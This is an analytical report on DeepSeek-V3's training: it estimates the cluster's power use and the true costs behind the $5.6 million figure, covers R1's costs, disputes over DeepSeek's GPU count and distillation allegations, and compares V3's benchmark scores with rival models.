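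Newer hardware removes much of the problem. Nvidia's GB300 racks connect 72 GPUs over NVLink at 1.8 terabytes per second each, four and a half times the H800's NVLink bandwidth. A group of 64 GPUs holding V3's experts fits in one rack, so tokens don't have to cross the slower network to reach an expert. On the earlier GB200, Nvidia's library sent tokens to experts on 64 GPUs in 0.68 milliseconds, about a seventh of the time it took on H100s.

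## How much power the training cluster needed

DeepSeek has not published the V3 cluster's power draw or location, so any megawatt figure for it is an estimate. But it did publish the number of GPUs, and researchers have metered very similar servers during training. Based on that count and those measurements, the cluster and its cooling probably drew about 2.6 to 3.0 megawatts (MW) and used about 3.5 to 4.1 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity over the whole run. A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, and a gigawatt-hour is the amount a 1,000 MW site uses in an hour.

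### Adding up the ratings

The simplest estimate counts only the GPUs. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, and the H800 has the same rating, so 2,048 H800s come to 1.43 MW.

Each server also contains ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Nvidia rates its own eight-GPU H100 server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts (kW), including 5.6 kW for the GPUs. At that rating, 256 servers need 2.61 MW.

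The network and storage add an estimated 0.17 MW. With 64-port switches, each of the network's eight planes needs 12 switches to connect 256 servers, for a total of 96. At an assumed 1.5 kW each, the switches use 0.14 MW. An and colleagues describe 180 storage servers for about 1,250 GPU servers in DeepSeek's earlier Fire-Flyer 2 cluster. The same ratio gives 37 storage servers for V3, which use about 0.03 MW at an assumed 0.7 kW each. Even if the true power per switch and per storage server is twice what is assumed here, the final estimate rises by less than a tenth.

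The last step is to add cooling and electrical losses, which engineers measure with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total power divided by the power its computers draw. At a PUE of 1.2, every megawatt of computing needs another 0.2 MW for everything else. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant operators such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others. Chinese planners want data centres in Inner Mongolia, where the climate is cold, to stay below 1.2, according to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*. Since we don't know the site's location, a range of 1.2 to 1.4 seems reasonable. Multiplying the ratings by this range gives a total of 3.3 to 3.9 MW.

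### What servers draw during training

A server's power rating is a maximum to design for, and servers rarely reach it. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered an eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory while it spent eight hours training a 13-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about images. The GPUs were busy 93% of the time, and the server drew a median of 7.92 kW and a maximum of 8.42 kW. Even in a stress test that pushed the GPUs and CPUs as hard as possible, it peaked at 8.48 kW, 17% below its rating.

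That server worked alone, whereas V3's servers constantly exchanged data. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined the Brookhaven measurements with public data from a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud. In the most relevant test, 64 servers trained a 175-billion-parameter model for 57 minutes and drew an average of 7.67 kW each, apparently including their share of the network switches' power. The Brookhaven language-model run averaged 7.79 kW, or 76% of the rating, the highest of the nine workloads in the study. Predicting power draw from ratings gave errors of 27–37%.

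In a third study, *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on clusters of up to 2,048 H100s, as many GPUs as DeepSeek used. As the cluster grew from 128 to 2,048 GPUs, the speed per GPU fell by 37% because the GPUs spent more time waiting for data, but the power per GPU fell only from 658 watts to 620. So V3's utilisation of 39% doesn't imply that its GPUs drew much less than their rated power. At 620 watts each, eight GPUs draw about 5 kW, so other parts account for more than a third of the power in a server drawing 7.8 kW.

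All three studies measured dense models or older image models, and a mixture-of-experts model might behave differently. Go, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training*, tested dense and mixture-of-experts models on 64 H100s and on 32 H200s, a version with more memory. The mixture-of-experts models spent most of their GPU time on communication, which could mean lower power. But long pipelines raised peak power, and overlapping communication with computation raised peak temperatures. DeepSeek used both techniques, and its network between servers was much faster than the one in the study. It seems fair to assume about 7.8 kW per server for V3 too, though the actual figure could easily have been half a kilowatt higher or lower.

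### The estimate for the whole cluster

The measured column in the table gives the estimated average power the site drew during training, and the rated column is closer to the capacity an engineer would have built.

| | Measured average | Rated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU server | 7.8 kW | 10.2 kW |
| 256 GPU servers | 2.00 MW | 2.61 MW |
| Network and storage | 0.17 MW | 0.17 MW |
| All computers | 2.17 MW | 2.78 MW |
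| Whole site, PUE of 1.2 | 2.6 MW | 3.3 MW |
| Whole site, PUE of 1.4 | 3.0 MW | 3.9 MW |

The run drew 2.6 to 3.0 MW for 56.7 days, using 3.5 to 4.1 GWh. An extra week of idling because of faults would have added only about 0.1 GWh, based on the 1.86 kW that the Brookhaven server drew when idle.

Many published estimates are lower because they multiply GPU-hours by the power rating of the GPU alone. Newkirk and colleagues point out that Meta does this for its Llama models. For V3, this method gives 2.0 GWh, about half of the fuller estimate. The energy figures for two training runs are therefore not directly comparable if only one includes the rest of the server and the cooling.

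By 2024, DeepSeek had already been running a cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, that drew more power than V3 required. An and colleagues list 2,500 watts for one of its eight-GPU servers, compared with 4,200 for Nvidia's DGX A100. Nvidia's maximum rating for the DGX is 6,500 watts, so both figures are probably for servers in use, not maximum ratings. At 2,500 watts each, Fire-Flyer 2's 1,250 servers draw about 3.1 MW before storage, network and cooling, about 50% more than V3's servers.

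### What a site of this size looks like

The machine room could be smaller than a tennis court. At Brookhaven, five servers share a rack with a 70 kW power supply. At that density, V3's 256 servers would fill 52 racks, and the network and storage might take ten more. At three square metres per rack, including aisles, the room would cover about 190 square metres. With ordinary air cooling, each rack might hold only two such servers, and the room would cover about 410 square metres. Transformers, backup batteries and cooling machinery would need additional space.

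Nearly all the electricity the computers use turns into heat. For V3 that was about 2.2 MW, as much as 1,100 two-kilowatt room heaters produce. Brookhaven cools its racks with water at 15.5 °C, which flows through a heat exchanger in the back door of each rack and keeps the surrounding air at about 24 °C. A few chillers of the size used in large office buildings could supply enough cold water for V3's cluster. In a cold region, outside air could provide much of the cooling for part of the year.

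The grid connection would have to cover the cluster's rated load with cooling, up to 3.9 MW. Local distribution lines in China usually run at 10,000 volts, so 3.9 MW would draw about 225 amps. An ordinary distribution line can normally carry this, so the site wouldn't need its own high-voltage line. San Diego uses about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI. The city has around 1.4 million people, so V3's cluster used about as much electricity as 5,000 residents, including their share of what the city's businesses use.

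But the load would be less steady than a town's. Newkirk and colleagues found that power draw repeatedly rises and falls while language models train, and they warn that this may affect grid stability. The servers in a training run also work in sync, so a fault can stop all of them at once. Such a fault could have cut the draw of V3's servers from 2.0 MW to about 0.5 MW. Power supply problems can also slow a run. In experiments by Go and colleagues, a power failure in one server made its GPUs run more than four times slower, which held up the whole pipeline.

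### Comparison with other AI sites

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, eight times as many GPUs as DeepSeek used. If each GPU needed as much power as estimated for V3, Meta's cluster drew about 21 to 24 MW with cooling. Training took 30.84 million GPU-hours and would have used 39 to 46 GWh, about 11 times as much energy as training V3.

The largest sites of 2026 are far bigger. Epoch AI ranks data centres by the power capacity of their computers, excluding cooling, so the table uses the rated 2.8 MW for V3 and eight times that for Llama. According to Epoch AI, Summit, a US government machine, had the highest power capacity of any AI supercomputer in January 2019. The table's entry for the Chinese site comes from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

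| Site or cluster | Power capacity | Compared with V3's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 MW | 1 |
| Summit, 2019 | 13 MW | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22 MW | 8 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China, 2026 | 221 MW | 80 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, 2026 | 824 MW | 300 |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | 946 MW | 340 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, 2026 | 1,037 MW | 370 |

Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and that uncertainty matters little when the gap is a factor of several hundred. A more important limit on the comparison is that these sites can run many jobs at once, including answering users' queries, so New Carlisle's capacity is not the power needed for one training run.

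Power needs also depend on the type of chip. Epoch AI thinks the Chinese site uses Huawei's Ascend 910C and estimates that its computing capacity equals that of 123,000 H100s. That works out to 1.8 kW per H100 equivalent, compared with about 1.4 kW per GPU in V3's cluster at rated power. With chips like Huawei's at the same utilisation, DeepSeek would have needed about a third more power.

A few megawatts were enough to train V3 to match the leading models of 2024 on many tests, but the gap in computing capacity between its cluster and the largest sites has widened quickly. When DeepSeek released V3, the leading site, Colossus 1, had the capacity of about 100,000 H100s, roughly 50 times that of V3's cluster. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. On that trend, it now exceeds a million H100s, or more than 500 times V3's cluster.

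### The same run on 2026 chips

Repeating V3's training on newer chips would take less power, though the saving is smaller than the saving in GPU-hours. The estimate below covers Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 and rests on these assumptions:

- The model and its 14.8 trillion training tokens are unchanged, and context extension and post-training add the same share of GPU-hours as they did for DeepSeek.
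- The chips sustain the speeds from Nvidia's 256-GPU tests given earlier, 4,912 tokens per second for a GB200 and 6,338 for a GB300.
- A GB200 needs 2.4 kW, including its share of the server and cooling. This is the figure that Epoch AI uses to estimate the power of planned sites.
- A GB300 needs between 2.4 and 3.5 kW. The higher value comes from Epoch AI's totals for sites that combine the two chips.

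| | H800 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 2.79 million | 0.88 million | 0.68 million |
| Energy | 3.5–4.1 GWh | 2.1 GWh | 1.6–2.4 GWh |
| GPUs needed to finish in 57 days | 2,048 | 648 | 504 |
| Power of the whole site | 2.6–3.0 MW | 1.6 MW | 1.2–1.8 MW |

Nine racks of GB200s or seven racks of GB300s would be enough, at 72 GPUs per rack. With GB200s, GPU-hours would fall by more than two-thirds, but energy use would fall by only 40–50% because each GB200 uses much more power than an H800.

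The GB200 estimate could be too low or too high. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports a lower speed for the same chip, 4,020 tokens per second, which would raise it to 2.6 GWh. But Epoch AI's figure is for power capacity, and if GB200 servers draw about three-quarters of their maximum during training, as H100 servers do, the run would use about 1.6 GWh.

DeepSeek could also have reduced the power it needed by using fewer H800s for longer, with roughly the same total energy. Memory limits how few it could have used, because the parameters and their training data alone fill 117 of these GPUs. On 256 GPUs, a straightforward 16-bit setup would need 199.5 gigabytes per GPU, so the engineers would have to rely heavily on memory-saving methods to fit V3 into the 80 gigabytes each H800 has. A 256-GPU cluster would draw only 0.3 to 0.4 MW, but even at DeepSeek's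 original speed per GPU, the run would take about 15 months, and other companies would have released better models by then.

### Power for one run and for the whole company

The estimate of 2.6 to 3.0 MW covers one training run. It leaves out the experiments that led to V3, other models in development and the service that handles users' requests. If Fire-Flyer 2 was running at full load at the same time, its servers and V3's together drew about 5 MW before cooling.

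Running DeepSeek's service soon took almost as many servers as training V3 had. DeepSeek reported that over one day in February 2025, answering requests to V3 and R1 occupied an average of about 227 eight-GPU H800 servers. If those servers drew as much power as they would in training, the service would use as much electricity in about nine weeks as the whole V3 training run. Unlike training, the service uses power for as long as people use it, and needs more as their number grows.

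In April 2026, DeepSeek was hiring staff for its own data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, to meet its growing need for computing, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). The Energy Mag puts the planned capacity at 1 gigawatt, more than 300 times the power of V3's training site. At full load, it would use as much electricity in about four hours as V3's entire training run did.

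## What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek got $5.576 million by multiplying V3's 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. It did not pay this rent, because it trained V3 on its own cluster. The total would be $4.2 million at $1.50 per GPU-hour and $8.4 million at $3. Pre-training makes up $5.328 million of the $5.576 million, context extension $238,000 and post-training only $10,000.

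DeepSeek added a warning in the same paragraph of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The total covers only the official training run, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". (In an ablation experiment, engineers train a model with and without some feature to see what the feature contributes.)

### How the warning got lost

The technical report came out on 26 December 2024, and for a month the figure mostly interested specialists. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, and by the end of that month "$6M" was the main headline about DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Many commentators compared the figure with the billions that American companies were spending on AI, but those billions were whole budgets, including buildings, staff and chips for years to come.

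On 27 January, Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company. Investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips. The shares rose almost 9% the next day. Patel and colleagues thought the fear was misplaced, because DeepSeek's models had increased demand for GPUs and pushed up H100 prices.

Much of the coverage also applied the $5.6 million to R1, the model people were talking about, when the figure was for V3. DeepSeek had not yet published what R1 cost. Even careful critics could miss DeepSeek's warning about what the figure excluded. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that the cited numbers were "not yet true", and later added a note that DeepSeek had itself stated what they left out.

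Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a fairer comparison in the January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models DeepSeek compared V3 with, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that figure covers the same things as DeepSeek's, V3 was cheaper by a factor of perhaps five or ten, not several hundred. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter chip controls, but had no obvious reason to understate Anthropic's own training costs.

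### Hardware and power

Buying V3's cluster would have cost far more than $5.6 million. At the $30,000 market price Lambert uses for an H100, plus an assumed $10,000 per GPU for the rest of the server, 2,048 GPUs would cost about $82 million. Zhao and colleagues, in their paper on V3's hardware, put the cost of a network for 2,048 GPUs at about $9 million, which is more than the reported cost of the whole training run.

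But this $91 million should not be added to the $5.6 million, because a rental price already includes a share of the hardware cost, along with electricity. The run also occupied the cluster for about 57 days, and DeepSeek could use the same machines for other work before and afterwards. The table estimates what an hour of one GPU costs its owner, assuming the machines are always busy and have a working life of three or five years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly suggested five years for Nvidia chips in a leaked investor meeting, extracts of which appear in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026).

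| Cost per GPU-hour | Five-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Server, at $40,000 per GPU | $0.91 | $1.52 |
| Network, at $4,400 per GPU | $0.10 | $0.17 |
| Electricity, at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| Total | $1.12 | $1.80 |

DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour seems reasonable, because it leaves some money for the building, technicians and idle time. The 3.5 to 4.1 GWh of electricity estimated in the previous section would cost only about $0.3 million, or 5–6% of the reported total.

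The purchase price of a cluster matters to a company that can't rent one. DeepSeek builds all its own clusters, according to Liang, so it had to find the money for one before it could start a "$5.6 million" run.

### Experiments and failed runs

The $5.6 million doesn't cover the GPU time DeepSeek spent deciding how to train V3. The technical report gives enough detail to estimate a rough lower limit for that time. DeepSeek tested multi-token prediction, the bias method for balancing experts, and FP8 training by training a small model and a large one with and without each technique. The small model used about 2.4 billion parameters for each token and the large one about 20.9 billion. From these figures, the usual rule of thumb gives the approximate compute for each set of four runs.

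| Experiment | Tokens per run, small model | Tokens per run, large model | FLOPs for all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 1.33 trillion | 0.54 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Balancing the experts | 1.33 trillion | 0.58 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| FP8 against BF16 | 1.33 trillion | about 0.9 trillion | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Total | | | 6.2 × 10²³ |

These experiments used just under a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training. At V3's training speed, that is about 500,000 GPU-hours, worth $1 million. The true figure is a little lower if some of the comparisons shared a run.

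DeepSeek surely ran many more experiments than it published. It must have tried ideas that failed, and it needed to choose the mix of training text, the learning rate and the number of experts. Lambert estimates that pre-training experiments used two to four times the compute of the reported run, which would cost $11–22 million at $2 per GPU-hour. He has no inside information about DeepSeek and bases the estimate on the usual practice of AI laboratories, which test ideas in thousands of runs on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters before training a large one. Lambert's team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the post-training recipe for one release, Tülu 3.

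The lower half of Lambert's range fits more easily into the time available. DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 and V3 in late December, and V3's final training run took about two of those months. Twice the reported GPU-hours would have occupied the 2,048-GPU cluster for another 113 days, which is possible. Four times as many would have taken 227 days, so DeepSeek would have needed other GPUs as well, such as the A100s in Fire-Flyer 2.

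The cost of V2 could also count toward V3's. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention for V2, a method that greatly reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Patel and colleagues report that developing it took a team several months. V2 trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek reported 172,800 H800 GPU-hours per trillion, so its pre-training would cost $2.8 million at the same rental rate. But V2 was also a product in its own right, so how much of its cost to assign to V3 is a matter of choice.

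There is no published figure for abandoned full-size runs, but each complete one would have added $5.3 million.

### Staff and data

Lambert counts 139 technical authors on the V3 report and thinks their pay could easily exceed $10 million a year, nearly twice the price of the final run. Ten million dollars is only about $72,000 per author, so it is probably a low estimate. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 and cite claims that it offered some promising candidates more than $1.3 million. If each author cost $200,000 on average, the annual bill was about $28 million.

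Pay is a much smaller share of the cost of running a large AI company. *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), quotes Liang as saying that computing takes most of the money even at American companies with very high salaries. Pay can still be large relative to the cost of V3's final run, because that run used a small cluster for two months and the staff worked on the model for much longer.

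The cost of data is the hardest to estimate. DeepSeek hasn't published what it spent on collecting and filtering 14.8 trillion tokens, work that mostly requires ordinary processors and people's time. Supervised fine-tuning used 1.5 million examples. DeepSeek saved money by having its own models write many of the answers, with people checking some of them. Having people check every example at $1 each would have added $1.5 million, or 150 times the rent for the post-training GPU-hours.

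Data seems to have become a larger expense since then. In 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), a selection from the same investor meeting, Liang says DeepSeek can't afford as much high-quality human-labelled data as American companies buy. About half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. DeepSeek was then working on models that carry out tasks for users, so V3's team may have spent its time differently. But a low data budget can leave out a lot of work by highly paid researchers.

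### R1 and the $294,000 figure

V3's post-training also relied on the output of a model from the R1 series. The 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training don't include training that earlier model, which Lambert identifies as R1-Lite. DeepSeek has not said what it cost.

The well-known version of R1 came later, when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to V3's base model. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated the cost of this training from details in the R1 paper. It assumed 8,000 training steps, 65,536 answers per step and 4,000 tokens per answer, which gave 6.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, or about $1 million at V3's utilisation. A second round of reinforcement learning might have doubled this, but Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for the whole process because its guess for the number of answers might have been too high.

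DeepSeek published the actual figures for R1's training in September 2025, in a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. The training used 512 H800s, and the paper again assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a first model trained by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
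| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate was about three times too high, and it would have been much further off if two errors hadn't partly cancelled out. According to the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek generated 512 answers per step for R1-Zero, less than a hundredth of what Epoch AI had assumed. The GPUs also did this work far less efficiently than pre-training, because a model writes its answers one token at a time and the GPUs spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating. With 4,000 tokens per answer, they averaged only about 2% of their rated speed, when Epoch AI had considered even 5% unrealistically low. The true figure was probably a little higher than 2% because answers grew longer during training.

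The $294,000 figure covers only the steps that turned V3's base model into R1. As with the $5.6 million, some news reports presented it as the full price of training, and they compared it with the more than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had mentioned for training its models. Adding the base model brings R1's cost to about $5.9 million, which still excludes experiments, staff and data. DeepSeek stated in *Nature* that it had used A100s to prepare the R1 experiments on a smaller model, work that the $294,000 leaves out.

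If the earlier R1 model whose outputs were used to train V3 cost about as much as the published R1, including it would add 5% to V3's reported cost. This is probably one of the smallest omissions.

### Training on rivals' outputs

In late January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms of service forbid competitors from doing this. Patel and colleagues also thought some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI. Soon after V3's release, users had noticed that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT.

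None of this proves deliberate copying. Lambert points out that so much ChatGPT text is now on the web that the allegation is hard to prove and companies would struggle to filter the text out. DeepSeek denied to the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It also said it had not intentionally added OpenAI's outputs to the base model's training data, but acknowledged that web pages in that data contained some. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the matter. It hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied that reasoning in bulk.

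Anthropic made a more specific allegation in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using fake accounts to collect answers from Claude. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. The exchanges came too late to affect V3 or the original R1.

Buying fine-tuning examples from a rival would have added little to DeepSeek's costs. If all 1.5 million had come from GPT-4o, at 1,000 tokens each, they would have cost $15,000 at OpenAI's price of $10 per million output tokens. Generating all 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens the same way would have cost $148 million, so bought answers can't have made up much of V3's pre-training text.

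The effect on development costs could be much larger. A company that trains on a stronger model's answers gets part of the benefit of that model's research and human-labelled data without paying for them. Even a fairly small set of good answers can be valuable. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 samples, some 6.4 billion tokens, to turn V3's base model into a competent reasoner in the final fine-tuning. If the allegations are true, V3's low cost partly reflects research that another company had already paid for. This would matter more for advancing the frontier than for reaching a fixed level of capability, because a company aiming for a fixed level can usually find a stronger model to learn from.

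### How many GPUs DeepSeek had

Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending depend mainly on how many GPUs it owned. Patel and colleagues believed in January 2025 that it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, which it shared with the hedge fund High-Flyer. They counted about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s and orders for many H20s, a much slower Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China after the United States restricted the H800. They estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. For details of the count, they refer readers to a model that SemiAnalysis sells.

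Amodei's essay also mentions 50,000 Hopper chips, costing about $1 billion, and concludes that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American AI companies. But Amodei was repeating published reports and warned that they might be wrong, so his essay isn't independent evidence for the 50,000 figure.

Lambert cites estimates that DeepSeek's GPU fleet was equivalent to 20,000 to 50,000 A100s, and attributes the higher one to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. An A100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is less than a third of an H100's, so even 50,000 A100s are equivalent to only about 16,000 H100s. Lambert suggests that the GPUs alone probably cost more than $1 billion, and then estimates that running DeepSeek cost about $500 million a year. But $1 billion would buy 33,000 H100s at $30,000 each, so the $500 million looks high for a fleet of the size Lambert describes. Lambert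 also admits to knowing little about business costs in China.

Liang's own figure is lower. At the investor meeting in May 2026, he reportedly said that DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 "H" cards, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two, so it must have had fewer than 10,000 before those deliveries. "H" presumably means the H100 or H800, although many later accounts wrote "H100".

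The transcript leaked in July 2026. The Chinese technology site Huxiu published a full copy, *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026), with a warning that software had transcribed the recording, that numbers may be wrong and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text. There is still good reason to think the meeting was real. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the content, according to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) in the newspaper National Business Daily. The South China Morning Post also covered the transcript in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026).

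The table converts these figures to H100 equivalents, using each chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. An H800 counts as one H100, an A100 as 0.32 and an H20 as 0.15. The conversion for SemiAnalysis's figure is based on the assumption that the 30,000 GPUs that weren't H800s or H100s were H20s.

| Source of the figure | Date | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| V3's cluster and Fire-Flyer 2, from DeepSeek's papers | 2024 | 5,200 |
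| Estimates cited by Interconnects | January 2025 | 6,300–15,800 |
| Patel and colleagues | January 2025 | 24,500 |
| Liang, before the new deliveries | early 2026 | under 10,000 |
| Liang, after the new deliveries | May 2026 | 20,000 |

Converting to H100 equivalents removes about half of the apparent gap, because 50,000 Hopper GPUs with that many H20s are equivalent to fewer than 25,000 H100s. DeepSeek may also not have received all the H20s it ordered, since the United States began requiring licences for them in April 2025. But even without any H20s, the 20,000 H800s and H100s in SemiAnalysis's estimate are more than twice what Liang's statement allows for early 2026.

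The two accounts can both be true only if they count different things. Perhaps High-Flyer used more than half of the shared GPUs and Liang left those out, or he left out GPUs that were answering users' requests. Otherwise, one of the figures is wrong, and there is some reason for caution about both. Liang was raising money, and a small fleet makes DeepSeek look both efficient and in need of funds. If DeepSeek had obtained H100s despite the export rules, it would also have had a reason not to mention them. SemiAnalysis was estimating a private company's chip holdings from outside.

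Liang's figure fits better with what DeepSeek has published. Its two documented clusters are equivalent to about 5,200 H100s, and in February 2025 it needed an average of about 1,800 H800s to serve all its users. A fleet of under 10,000 would cover this and leave room for research. DeepSeek probably had much less computing power in early 2025 than "50,000 Hopper GPUs" suggested, though still several times what the final V3 run used.

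### Repeating the run, developing the model and running the company

The right cost figure depends on what someone wants to know. The table uses the estimates above and includes one year of development staff costs at Lambert's figure of $10 million.

| Question | Costs to include | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What would it cost to repeat the run? | GPU-hours at a rent of $1.50 to $3 | $4–8 million |
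| What did it cost to develop V3? | Final run, experiments and a year's pay | $27–38 million, plus data |
| What did it cost to run DeepSeek for a year? | All GPUs, electricity and staff | $130–640 million |

The first estimate assumes a team that already has working software, prepared data and the right settings. In January 2025, Lambert thought others would have to pay far more than $5.5 million to match V3, because they would need to hire scarce engineers and solve many of the same problems again. He expected the figure to become realistic within a few years. DeepSeek and Nvidia have since released much of the necessary software, so the cost of repeating the training is now closer to the cost of renting the GPUs.

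The range for the whole company is wide mainly because sources disagree about its GPUs. The lower end assumes 10,000 H100 equivalents at the hardware prices used earlier, with the cost spread over four years. The upper end spreads SemiAnalysis's $2.5 billion for servers and their operation over the same period, before adding researchers' pay.

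## How close to the frontier the model was, and what later models needed

V3's low cost is surprising only if the model was about as good as others that cost far more. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 scored higher than GPT-4o on 20 of the 22 standard tests DeepSeek ran, and higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 16.

### V3's scores against its rivals

The table gives half of these results, as percentages.

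| Test | V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 75.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions in English) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 64.8 | 59.3 | 51.3 |
| FRAMES (questions about very long texts) | 73.3 | 80.5 | 72.5 |
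| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 (a harder mathematics competition) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| Codeforces (share of human competitors beaten) | 51.6 | 23.6 | 20.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| Aider-Edit (editing existing code) | 79.7 | 72.9 | 84.2 |

V3's biggest leads were in mathematics and contest programming. It trailed Claude in science and practical software engineering, and it trailed both rivals on a test of English factual knowledge. DeepSeek attributes the lower English score to devoting more of the training text to Chinese knowledge, which fits V3's lead on the Chinese version of the test. The three MMLU scores are too close to show a meaningful difference.

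Part of the lead in mathematics came from the R1-series answers used in V3's post-training. In DeepSeek's test on V2.5, an older model, training on such answers raised the MATH-500 score from 74.6 to 83.2 and roughly doubled the average response length, from 769 to 1,510 tokens. If V3 gained as much, its 12-point lead over Claude on that test would have been about 3 points without the R1 answers.

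The comparison with GPT-4o also favors V3 slightly, because DeepSeek used the May 2024 version even though OpenAI had released newer ones in August and November. For Claude, it used the October version, which was only two months old.

DeepSeek also tested how well the models handled open-ended requests, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, V3 scored 85.5, Claude 85.2 and GPT-4o 80.4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, V3 led by a much wider margin, with 70.0 against 52.0 for Claude and 51.1 for GPT-4o. These results are weaker evidence, because an AI judge can reward writing style over correctness.

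Comparing base models is the best way to judge pre-training, because they have not yet been fine-tuned or trained on R1's answers. DeepSeek ran the base versions of V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B through the same tests. V3 did much better on MMLU-Pro (64.4 against 52.8) and MATH (61.6 against 49.0), while Llama did better on reading comprehension and several tests of common sense. They were almost equal at predicting text, the task both were trained for, with V3 at 0.548 bits per byte and Llama at 0.542, where lower is better. V3's training used about an eleventh of the computation that Llama's did.

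### How many months V3 trailed by

V3 came out seven months after the version of GPT-4o it was compared with. SemiAnalysis also found the two models about level. It averaged their results on four benchmarks, scaling each so that the best model of the period scored 100, and got 95.5 for GPT-4o and 94.1 for V3. By the same method, open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, more than a year after its release.

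DeepSeek-V3 seems to have been three to seven months behind the best models that answer without long reasoning. Seven months, the age of the GPT-4o version it was compared with, is probably too long an estimate, since V3 beat GPT-4o on most of DeepSeek's tests. Two months, the age of the Claude version, is too short, because Claude was still ahead on some of the hardest tests.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview was already out when DeepSeek released V3, and DeepSeek claimed the lead in mathematics only among models that don't reason at length. DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1, followed o1-preview by four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest in January 2025, about when R1 came out.

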